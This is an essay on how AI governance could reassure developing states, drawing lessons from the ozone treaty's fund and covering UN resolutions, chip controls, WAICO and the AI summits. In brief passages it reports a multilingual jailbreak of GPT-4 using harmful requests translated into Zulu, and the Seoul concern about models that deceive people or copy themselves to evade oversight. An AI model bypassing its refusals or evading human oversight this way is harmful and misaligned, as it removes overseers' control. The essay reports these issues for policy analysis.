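Some donors worried that the fund would set a precedent for other negotiations. A delegate from "a major potential contributor", presumably the United States, said that it should not. The members added a clause under which the fund was "without prejudice" to future arrangements on other environmental issues. Malaysia's delegate said in Nairobi that the fund did set a precedent and could well serve as a model.

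### What the fund paid for

The fund calculates a grant by taking the incremental cost of changing over and subtracting what the factory saves. Suppose a refrigerator maker spends 1.2 million dollars on new equipment and 100,000 on retraining. The substitute chemicals cost 200,000 more each year, and the fund agrees to cover that for two years. The new process wastes less material, which saves 200,000 over the same period. The grant would be 1.2 million plus 100,000 plus 400,000, minus 200,000, or 1.5 million dollars. If the owner also doubled the factory's capacity, he or she would have to pay for the expansion. These figures are invented, but the categories come from the list the members adopted in London.

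The numbers in this subtraction are open to dispute. A factory owner knows more about the likely savings than the committee does and gets a larger grant by understating them. The committee must also decide how many years of higher running costs to cover. In 2016, 25 years after the fund began, its report to UNEP still had an item headed "Uncertainty on incremental operating cost in the foam sector".

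Open bargaining determined the largest grants. In Beijing in late 1999, India asked for 101 million dollars to close its CFC production, after lowering an earlier demand, and the developed states offered 59 million. According to India Environment Portal's *To fix the hole*, they settled on 82 million, with the last payment due in 2009. India made 23,000 tonnes of CFCs a year at the time, so the grant came to about 3,600 dollars per tonne of annual output. China made 50,000 tonnes and received 150 million, or 3,000 dollars per tonne. India's settlement was close to 80 million, the midpoint between its demand and the donors' offer, which suggests that negotiating skill mattered about as much as accounting.

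*The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995) reported that India expected about $2 billion for its whole phase-out and had received just over $10 million. Both figures are hard to judge, because the $2 billion was an expectation and the fund was only four years old. By 1999, the fund had paid out $876 million to 110 developing countries, according to India Environment Portal's *Ozone protection*, and India was still unhappy with its share.

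Some of the money paid for a temporary solution. *Conversion and Final Report* (2004), from UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, covers seven Chinese foam companies that stopped using the chemical CFC-11. One switched to water and the other six to HCFC-141b, which damages the ozone layer less. China later had to phase out HCFC-141b too. The fund granted China 265 million dollars in 2011 to cut its use of chemicals like HCFC-141b, according to IISD (2011), a research institute's news service. It then committed up to 385 million to end China's production of them by 2030 (IISD, 2013).

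Between 1991 and April 2013, the fund approved about 3 billion dollars for work that would eliminate more than 460,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the harm they do. That is about 6,500 dollars per tonne, based on figures in a UN statement reprinted by Pick-upau (2013), a Brazilian environmental group. Members have added to the fund since then, including a budget of 965 million dollars for 2024–2026. The amount approved in the first 22 years equals about 3 per cent of what climate donors promised to mobilise in a single year.

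Compliance has been very good. Every UN member state has joined, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls. Rich countries ended most CFC use in 1996, and developing countries did so in 2010. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the UN, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

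The best-known breach involved CFC-11, the chemical that the seven foam companies had given up. In 2018, scientists reported that its emissions had been rising for several years, and another team later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Grants to factories that register for them evidently do not stop others from using a banned chemical in secret, but monitoring stations abroad could detect the gas in the air.

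Members still use later deadlines to reassure developing states. In 2016, they agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and do not harm the ozone layer but warm the planet. The current version of UNEP's *Article 5* divides developing states into two groups. Most had to freeze their use of hydrofluorocarbons in 2024. The second group, which includes India and Pakistan, has until 2028, and its starting level depends partly on its average use from 2024 to 2026. As in the 1990s, a state in this group gets a higher allowance if it uses more in those years.

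### Why developing states joined

Scholars disagree about which part of the package persuaded developing states. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett puts great weight on the trade restrictions. A state that stays outside a treaty usually still benefits from the cleaner air or thicker ozone layer that others have paid for. Under the Montreal Protocol, it would also lose suppliers and customers, and more of them as other states joined. Barrett considers the payments important too, because they made joining worthwhile for developing states and made the threat of trade restrictions easier to defend as fair.

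The protocol's early membership supports him. Twenty-three developing states, among them Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Malaysia, had joined the protocol before the fund existed. The fund's first scale of contributions lists them with nothing to pay. Some may have joined expecting money later, but the ten-year delay and the fear of losing supplies seem more likely reasons.

Trade restrictions explain less well why China and India joined. Both made their own CFCs and had huge markets at home. An Indian chemical company, SRF, sent observers to London. In a 1996 chapter on the fund, subtitled "Partial Success Story", Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman emphasise the bargaining power of such states. The more CFCs a country might use in future, the more the others would pay for it to join.

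Both governments' statements fit this account. China's delegate in Nairobi linked his country's decision to join to the London amendment and its financial support. India's delegate in London said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. Neither statement proves that money was decisive, since a state that hopes for grants has a reason to say that grants matter. India also joined about six months before the ban on CFC exports to non-members took effect, so the timing is also consistent with Barrett's explanation.

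Cheap substitutes also helped. Spray cans could use other propellants at little cost, and Tolba praised Mexico for phasing out CFCs in aerosols faster than some developed nations. Other uses were harder, and Patten told parliament that substitutes still needed testing for toxicity and that nobody had found one for the related chemicals used to fight fires on aircraft. But on the whole the costs were low enough for the donors to promise to pay all of them, which they might never have done if each tonne had cost ten times as much to phase out.

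In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation in 1987, credits a combination of science, public opinion, UNEP's leadership and a treaty that its members could keep revising. As a participant, he may give diplomacy more credit than an outsider would, but his account also shows that the funding was nearly not agreed. The American government resisted additional funding until June 1990, the month of the London meeting.

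The years from 1987 to 1990 come closest to a test of these explanations. Developing states then had sympathetic wording and a ten-year delay, and faced the threat of trade restrictions, but they had no fund. More than twenty of them joined, but China and India, the two largest, did not. After the members promised to pay, China joined within a year and India within two. The test is imperfect because the evidence of ozone loss grew stronger in those years and the amendment that created the fund also tightened the trade rules. Still, the sympathetic wording and the delay, both available from the start, had not been enough for China or India.

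## The American and Chinese offers to developing states on AI

China joined the ozone treaty only after richer states promised to pay for the switch to new chemicals. On AI, China has more to offer than to ask for, because Chinese and American companies build most frontier models. The two governments compete for the support of developing states. In 2024 each proposed a resolution on AI to the UN General Assembly, which adopted both without a vote.

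The UN General Assembly adopted the American text, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), on 21 March as resolution 78/265. According to the legal note *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" came from an order President Biden had signed five months earlier, and the resolution had more than 120 co-sponsors. Brazil, Kenya and South Africa were among the 55 states listed on the first draft. The American ambassador called AI "an engine for us all to make up lost ground" on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, as reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

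The UN General Assembly then adopted China's text, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), on 1 July as resolution 78/311. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024), and the United States supported it.

### The two resolutions clause by clause

| | 78/265, American-led | 78/311, Chinese-led |
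|---|---|---|
| What it asks of developing states | As of all states: national AI rules, testing before release, ways to report faults, an end to systems that cannot comply with human rights law | To put AI into national development plans and make "necessary investments" |
| What it promises them | Help with connections, data, computing power, skills and regulation; technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | Training, technical assistance and voluntary joint laboratories; technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" |
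| Who pays | No named payer and no sum | No sum; more help encouraged from developed states and from developing states "in a position to do so" |
| What is binding | Nothing | Nothing |

The American text is much more specific about safety. Its sixth paragraph lists seventeen measures, from testing to labels on AI-generated content. The Assembly only "encourages" states to take them, where appropriate and in line with national priorities, so Kenya could support the resolution without adopting any of them. The strictest wording is in the fifth paragraph, where the Assembly calls on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law.

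China's text has no comparable list. Its preamble repeats that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and one paragraph asks governments to act against bias. It also describes the danger more mildly. In March the Assembly recognised that badly designed or misused AI systems "pose risks", whereas China's text, adopted in July, recognised that they "could pose potential risks and challenges".

The most direct answer to the growth objection is in the American text, where the Assembly stresses that the standard of safe, secure and trustworthy AI should "promote, not hinder" digital transformation. The preamble also describes the opposite danger, that AI without adequate safeguards could hinder progress towards the development goals. If a safety test would delay an X-ray system for the hospital in Kinshasa by a year, supporters of the test could cite the preamble, because a faulty system would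 harm patients, and opponents could cite the promise not to hinder digital transformation. As with the Brundtland definition of sustainable development, governments could agree on the wording because it does not settle such cases.

In resolution 78/311, which China proposed, the UN General Assembly notes with concern that actions inconsistent with international law could hinder the development of AI. The clause names no country but probably refers to American export controls, since China often calls them illegal.

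The Chinese text calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" in nearly the same words as the earlier American text. The American version appears in a long paragraph on the private sector, where the Assembly only recognises a need for collaboration towards such an environment. China gave the words their own paragraph and turned them into a call on the international community. American diplomats could hardly object to the phrase in July, since they had proposed it themselves in March.

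Neither text contains anything like the ozone treaty's promise to meet all agreed incremental costs. "On mutually agreed terms" means that a company can set its own price for its technology or refuse to share it, a difficulty Chris Patten described to the British parliament in 1990. The phrase about developing states "in a position to do so" suits China, which can help without giving up its status as a developing state, but it does not oblige China to help. Even the report on developing countries' difficulties that the Assembly requested in resolution 78/311 had to be funded from "existing resources".

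Munoz Tellez (2024), in *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint about the American text. She works at the South Centre, a think tank that developing states run in Geneva, but was writing in a personal capacity. She welcomes the goals but points out that the Assembly did not set out how to reach them or how a safety standard would promote development instead of hindering it. She also thinks the resolution should have distinguished between types of AI, and she hoped that the talks on the Global Digital Compact, a wider UN agreement, would produce something more concrete. Her article does not cover China's resolution, but that resolution also fails to set out how to reach its goals.

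General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, as Digital Watch's *US-led UN General Assembly Resolution* notes, and neither text started work on a treaty. That probably helps explain the long lists of sponsors, since a government could sign both while committing itself to very little. China reportedly co-sponsored the American one.

### Chips and the charge of exclusion

China's case to developing states focuses on the technology others refuse to sell them more than on the cost of safety standards. At the Security Council in September 2025, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, condemned "high fences around a small yard", adapting a phrase the Biden administration had used to promise strict controls on a small number of technologies. Ma also warned against letting AI governance become a game for a club of wealthy nations, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance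 Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

In Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others, the Greek technology site Infocom reported. According to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, Beijing sees American controls on chips and model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) as an attempt to keep technological hegemony.

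In October 2022, the United States introduced the main controls restricting China's ability to buy the most advanced AI chips and to make its own. The Commerce Department argued that China could use the chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to abuse human rights. The same chip can train a medical model or a military one, and the seller cannot reliably tell which after delivery. This is a serious argument. Chinese officials point out that the controls also hurt civilian companies, but that does not rebut it.

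The controls have also affected countries other than China. In October 2023 the United States began to require licences for chip sales to more than forty others, among them Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Vietnam, mainly because it feared that buyers there would pass the chips on. Sales can still be approved, but the licence requirement delays them and leaves the decision with American officials.

Shortly before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule. It let eighteen close allies buy advanced chips freely. It limited most other countries, including India, Indonesia and Brazil, to roughly 50,000 each through 2027, although their data centres could get more by meeting security conditions. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

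That rule is the best evidence for China's framing. It would have capped chip exports to countries that the United States did not accuse of misusing them. It would also have affected developing states very unequally, because small orders did not count towards the cap. A university in Barbados could have bought what it needed, while Indian companies planning large data centres might have reached the cap.

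Since then, Washington has made more decisions country by country. In December 2025 it decided to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell the H200, a fairly powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. According to Infocom, Nvidia nevertheless said in its annual report that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre computing market when its financial year ended in January 2026. Beijing is partly responsible, since Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell.

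In July 2026 the United States relaxed its chip curbs on the United Arab Emirates after Emirati support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline published alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Such support may make a government's promises not to resell chips more believable, but it doesn't make the chips harder to smuggle. Decisions like this make it easier for China to argue that security is a pretext for the curbs, even if the original concern about Chinese weapons was genuine.

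China's framing also has weaknesses. Beijing itself restricts exports, such as rare earths and other minerals that chip-makers use, so it does not object to export controls on principle. The American controls on chips do not depend on any common safety standard, so a state that rejected a standard because of them would avoid the cost of the tests but would not get any more chips.

Chinese companies can ease part of the problem by publishing model weights for anyone to download. In July 2026 one of them, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about ten H200 chips. A ministry in Lusaka could download it without asking the American or Chinese government, but would still have to own or rent the machines to run it.

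### China's road to an AI organisation

China's position has been fairly consistent since October 2023, when Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum for partners in the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. The initiative called for respect for national sovereignty and a larger voice for developing states, and it opposed barriers that disrupt the supply of AI technology. It also proposed to classify AI systems by risk and test them. Safety was therefore part of the Chinese offer from the start, though China left the design of the tests for later.

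In July 2025, Brazil hosted a meeting in Rio de Janeiro of the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also includes Russia, India, China and South Africa. The leaders issued a statement on AI governance, in which they wanted the UN to have the central role and defended each country's right to develop AI and set its own rules. India could agree to this as easily as China, since the statement fits what S. Jaishankar said at the UN the following year about each nation's right to build its own models.

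Later that month, three days after the United States published its plan for winning the AI race, China published an action plan that linked rule-making to "bridging the digital divide". Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its first task would be to draft technical and ethical guidelines, according to a foreign ministry official cited in Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

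The emphasis had changed a year later, when 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a report from SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists capacity-building as the organisation's first priority, followed by matching supply with demand. Xi called WAICO a major move to answer the call of the Global South, a loose term for developing states. António Guterres, who attended, described it as a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

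Eight more states, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half the world's population. The share is closer to two-fifths by ordinary population figures, and more than 40 per cent of those people live in China.

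Indonesia and Brazil joined WAICO, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which also belong to BRICS, did not. India's rivalry with China is an obvious possible reason for its absence. India could accept China's account of sovereignty in a joint statement and still not want an organisation based in Shanghai. These absences make it hard to treat WAICO as simply a product of BRICS, a suggestion that Magliveras (2026) mentions in his account of the agreement.

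### What the WAICO agreement requires

Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. Members aim to address AI risks together, coordinate governance rules and technical standards, and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI, which is the American phrase from 2024 with "ethical" added. But he lists no duty to test a model, report an accident or hold back a dangerous system. The main duty he describes is to pay the annual contribution. A member can leave with a year's notice if it settles what it owes.

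The agreement also covers only civilian AI, as both UN resolutions do. WAICO therefore cannot address the United States' stated reason for its chip controls, which is concern about how the Chinese military would use the chips.

WAICO could add safety duties later. Magliveras thinks it might adopt binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty. Its Council, where every member has a seat, first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 37 members, at least 25 must attend, and if exactly 25 attend and all vote, 17 votes are enough. Magliveras gives a figure of 13 votes for the original 29 signatories, but the correct number is 14, because two-thirds of a quorum of 20 is 13.3.

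China has no veto under these rules, so the other members could outvote it. They could also outvote Kenya or Brazil, even though the organisation promises to respect sovereignty. How much this matters depends on whether the Council ever tries to bind its members. The ozone fund gave developing states more protection because its decisions needed a majority of them as a separate group. Nearly every WAICO member is a developing state, and China counts itself as one, so a similar rule would put China in the same group as the countries it wants to help.

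WAICO's members will pay according to a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes of countries and an extra one for the least developed. The Council can also consider a member's wealth. Lesotho's share should be far smaller than China's, but in principle Lesotho has to pay, whereas developing states that joined the ozone treaty early owed nothing to its fund.

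WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort its aims. A Chinese chip company could therefore help to finance an organisation that introduces buyers to sellers, provided the Council saw no conflict of interest. WAICO may earn revenue from "cooperative projects" too.

The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, so Magliveras worries that WAICO could begin with three members, two of which would make a quorum. China's legislature has since ratified it, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). This self-published post relays a foreign ministry briefing of November 2026 and puts the number of founding members at 38. The ministry's spokesman said China was taking the lead, which suggests that other members had not yet ratified the agreement.

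Xi made his most specific promise the day after the signing, separately from the agreement. He offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to Infocom. If China divided them equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, each country would get about 37. That could supply most of the specialists the government needs in Dominica (population around 70,000), but would hardly be noticeable in Indonesia (about 280 million). The courses could help a ministry staff a regulator or run an AI system, but would not provide computing power.

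### What Washington offers instead

By September 2025 the United States had abandoned the approach behind its own resolution. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS reports that he also called concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or its future, an "ideological fixation". The administration had declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration earlier that year, but CSIS regards the speech as a sharper break.

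Eighteen months had passed since the American ambassador told the UN General Assembly that countries had to govern AI together. Developing states that had been reassured by resolution 78/265 had no way to hold the United States to it.

Under an executive order of July 2025, groups of American companies can propose AI export packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Federal agencies can support the packages they choose with loans, guarantees and feasibility studies. Exporters must still follow the chip controls, so the government could promote a package in Vietnam while requiring a licence for the chips in it.

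Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure. "Sovereign" has a different meaning in the BRICS statement. Under the American offer, a country might own its data centre, keep its citizens' records at home and adapt a model to its own language, which would be a real gain for a ministry that now sends its data abroad. But the country would depend on American suppliers for replacement chips and need permission under American export law to buy them.

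The export programme also shows that Washington rejects global governance but not common standards. According to CSIS, the order is meant to secure continued American dominance by spreading American technology, standards and governance models. If enough governments buy the packages, American technical standards will become normal in those countries without a treaty negotiation. A state that buys its AI from abroad could then choose between suppliers, but would have no part in drafting the standards that come with their products.

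### Reassurance and competition for customers

Reassurance and commercial interest are hard to separate in the Chinese offer. The training places and the vote in the Council are things developing states have asked for, and neither requires them to buy anything. But WAICO also has a platform for matching supply and demand. SESEC points out that most members have limited technology of their own, so Chinese companies are likely to do much of the supplying. It compares WAICO to the Belt and Road and questions whether members will get real variety or end up with Chinese-led standards.

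The signing took place on the eve of the World AI Conference, a trade event where Huawei showed a new computing system for large data centres. The Shanghai Municipal Government's account, *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), mentions the deals first in its headline, but the article lists international cooperation first and describes the signing as a major outcome.

The American offer since 2025 is almost entirely about markets, as the order behind it makes fairly clear. It may still help developing states. A subsidised loan for a data centre could bring AI to a country years earlier, and the lender's motive makes little difference to the patients or farmers who use the technology. Companies in donor countries also sold many of the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, but developing states held half the seats on the committee that spent the donors' money. Under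 the American programme, they can accept, bargain over or refuse a package.

Many governments have avoided choosing between the two. Of the 55 states on the first draft of the American resolution, seven are now members of WAICO: Brazil, Georgia, Kenya, Serbia, South Africa, Uzbekistan and Zambia. Zambia also co-hosted a UN meeting on AI capacity-building with China, according to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*. A state in this position can use the rivalry to bargain, asking the Americans to match Chinese training or a Chinese supplier to match American credit. Its bargaining power is greatest before it signs the first large contract, because moving a health ministry's records and software to another supplier later would be slow and expensive.

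The same competition could make safety standards harder to agree on. Neither offer includes a demanding safety requirement, so buyers have little reason to object that it would slow their growth. If the United States made independent testing a condition of sale, Kenya could turn to a Chinese supplier, and the WAICO agreement, as Magliveras describes it, would not require that supplier to insist on the same test. China would likewise risk losing buyers to American suppliers if it required testing first.

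## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have also discussed the safety of AI at a series of summits outside the United Nations. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Over the four summits, the texts that participants endorsed focused less on the dangers of frontier models and more on economic growth and access to AI. The number of states endorsing them rose from 28 to 89. It is disputed whether this wider support depended on playing down safety.

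### Bletchley Park: a duty that depends on capability

Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda were among the 28 states at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), all 28 and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and said they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

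The Bletchley Declaration responded cautiously to the objection that safety rules would slow growth, saying that countries "should consider the importance of a pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Rich countries evidently worried about the cost of safety rules too, since the British government, which hosted the summit, had used "pro-innovation" in the title of its own plan for AI regulation seven months earlier.

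"Proportionate" means that the burden should match the risk, so a chatbot that advises Kenyan farmers on seeds should need less testing than a model that could help someone design a virus. The signatories added that countries could classify risks according to "national circumstances", a phrase also used in the Paris climate agreement. Kenya could therefore put a system that reads X-rays in a lower risk class than the EU does.

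The promise of help was weaker. The signatories welcomed "development-orientated approaches and policies that could help developing countries" build up their AI capacity, but they did not commit anyone to providing that help or say how much it would cost.

In the sentence most important to the question of cost, the signatories affirmed that those who develop frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which they should meet through testing and evaluation. This assigns duties to companies by capability, whereas Kyoto's lists assigned them to countries roughly by wealth. Norway is rich but has no frontier developer, so it has no special duty here. A Chinese developer has the same responsibility as an American one, although China had no emissions limit under Kyoto.

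This division suits states that buy their AI from abroad, but it suits India less. An Indian company would take on the strongest responsibility as soon as it caught up with its American and Chinese competitors, even if India were still poor.

The declaration also leaves some doubt about when that would happen. It defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today" means November 2023, the definition now covers many models, including some that anyone can download. If "today" means whenever the definition is applied, it covers only the most advanced models at that time. The second reading seems more natural, but under it a company could release a model that was at the frontier two years ago without taking on any special responsibility, even if the model was still dangerous.

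None of this was enforceable, so a developer that skipped the tests would not have broken any rule. The signatories resolved to study the risks together, develop their own policies, support a scientific network and meet again in 2024.

### Seoul: a promise to define severe risk

In Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten high-income states and the EU agreed on a declaration that called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The next day, ministers from 27 states and the EU agreed on a longer statement. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda joined this second statement, but China and Brazil, which had signed at Bletchley Park, did not. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts.

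The ministers were more specific about danger than participants at any other summit have been. They described two kinds of severe risk: a model that gives meaningful help to someone outside government who wants chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

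The ministers also recognised two roles for governments. The first was to promote outside evaluation of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", which in practice concerned very few governments. The second was to set up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models available in their countries. This second role applies to Kenya as much as to the United States, because Kenyans use the same chatbots, and a government that took it seriously would have to pay for a regulator. The ministers acknowledged their "different domestic capacities" and the need for joint research and training with developing countries, but again promised no money.

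Sixteen companies made their own promises at Seoul. According to Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* (2026), an essay very critical of the industry, they undertook to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk and withhold models that exceeded them. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, among others, did publish frameworks, so the essay goes too far in dismissing these as empty promises "that did not see the light of day". But each company wrote its own thresholds, and no government could punish a company for ignoring them.

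### Paris: inclusive and sustainable AI

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025. Fifty-eight countries signed its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, including China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The African Union Commission and the EU also signed, according to the text and signatory list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

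"Inclusive" mainly meant closing digital divides. The signatories wanted help for developing countries to build AI capacity, attention to linguistic diversity and an AI market not dominated by a few companies. Their main practical measure was a platform to support AI in the public interest with data, computing power, training and finance. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, India and Chile among the nine founding members, so developing states helped to start the platform instead of having to wait for others to offer support.

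"Sustainable" covered both sustainable development in general and the energy that AI consumes, which the participants said they had discussed for the first time at such a summit. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and planned a network to study AI's effects on jobs.

The signatories gave safety one short paragraph. They praised the work of the earlier summits and "note[d]" the promises companies had made in Seoul, but included none of the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. They specifically promised to keep addressing the risk to reliable information, but did not repeat the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm.

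The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit statement, as Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reported. Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, which attacked excessive regulation that could cripple innovation, is the best guide to the American reasons. Like the Senate before Kyoto, he raised the growth objection on behalf of a rich country. The British government gave almost the opposite reason, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security.

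The statement required very little of those who did sign, and nobody had to test or restrict a model. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, both of which UN members had already agreed to. The founders of the public interest platform took on some work.

### New Delhi: seven pillars, all voluntary

India's summit in February 2026 was the first of the series held in a developing state. Its declaration has seven pillars, or "chakras", each with at least one voluntary product, such as a charter, a playbook or a platform (full text in Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026).

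| Pillar | What the endorsers support | What they mention as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | AI skills for workers, students and officials | Guiding principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Access for social empowerment | Wider use of AI to reach knowledge and services | A platform for sharing experience |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry | The Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks |
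| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Affordable AI that uses less energy | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |
| Science | More research infrastructure and joint work | A network of AI for science institutions |
| Democratizing AI resources | Cheaper access to what countries need to build and use AI | The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption and open-source applications | The Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses |

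The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". At Bletchley Park, governments had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them". In New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The later wording refers to security aspects instead of risks, drops the urgency, and omits actions to address them.

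The declaration's endorsers now present security mostly as a help to growth, calling it "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". Wiaterek and colleagues make the same argument when they cite the Kenyan payment service M-PESA. The endorsers have little need to answer the objection that safety standards slow growth, though, because the declaration contains no standard that could do so.

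The New Delhi declaration expresses its shared goal in Indian terms. Its opening principle is "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and a later one describes the world as one family. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, wrote in *AI Impact Summit* (2026) that its participants were left wondering what "welfare" and "happiness" meant in practice. Like the Brundtland definition of sustainable development, the declaration provides no test for deciding what meets its goal.

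The endorsers also promised to respect national sovereignty. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) counts sovereignty among the dominant themes of the main speeches, but speakers meant different things by it. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, wanted every government and hospital to have access to AI's "turn-on and turn-off button". Michael Kratsios repeated the American offer he had made at the UN and told the summit that real sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology".

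On 21 February, India announced 88 endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration, which the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States, China and the United Kingdom all endorsed the declaration.

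Endorsement was easy because the declaration is not binding. Indonesia could ignore the charter, the playbooks and the platforms without breaching it. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a text of two or three pages. For most of the tools, the endorsers only "take note", a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a document without agreeing to follow it.

### What the companies promised in New Delhi

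The duties in New Delhi were voluntary and fell on companies. The Indian government announced two commitments by frontier AI companies. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and India's Sarvam AI among the signatories. Three smaller Indian developers, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, also took part, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

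Under one commitment, companies will publish anonymous, aggregated information on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. This could help an Indian labour ministry find out whether call centres are replacing staff with AI, but it would not make a model safer.

The other commitment is to test models better in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first of its kind but notes that it is not binding. The testing could take a lot of work. A company that translates 1,000 English safety questions into India's 22 official languages has 22,000 answers to check, and it needs people who can judge them. Africa has more than 2,000 languages. A large American company can afford to cover many of them, but Soket may find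 even the Indian ones expensive.

Multilingual testing also matters for the dangers discussed at Bletchley Park. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu, and GPT-4 answered many that it would have refused in English. People in any country could use that weakness, so a commitment to multilingual testing may protect everyone, even if it looks like a concession to developing states.

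### Diluted or widened?

Some people who came to New Delhi to discuss AI safety left disappointed. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome. These discussions probably came too late, since the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials circulated on 10 February, already has the final wording on security.

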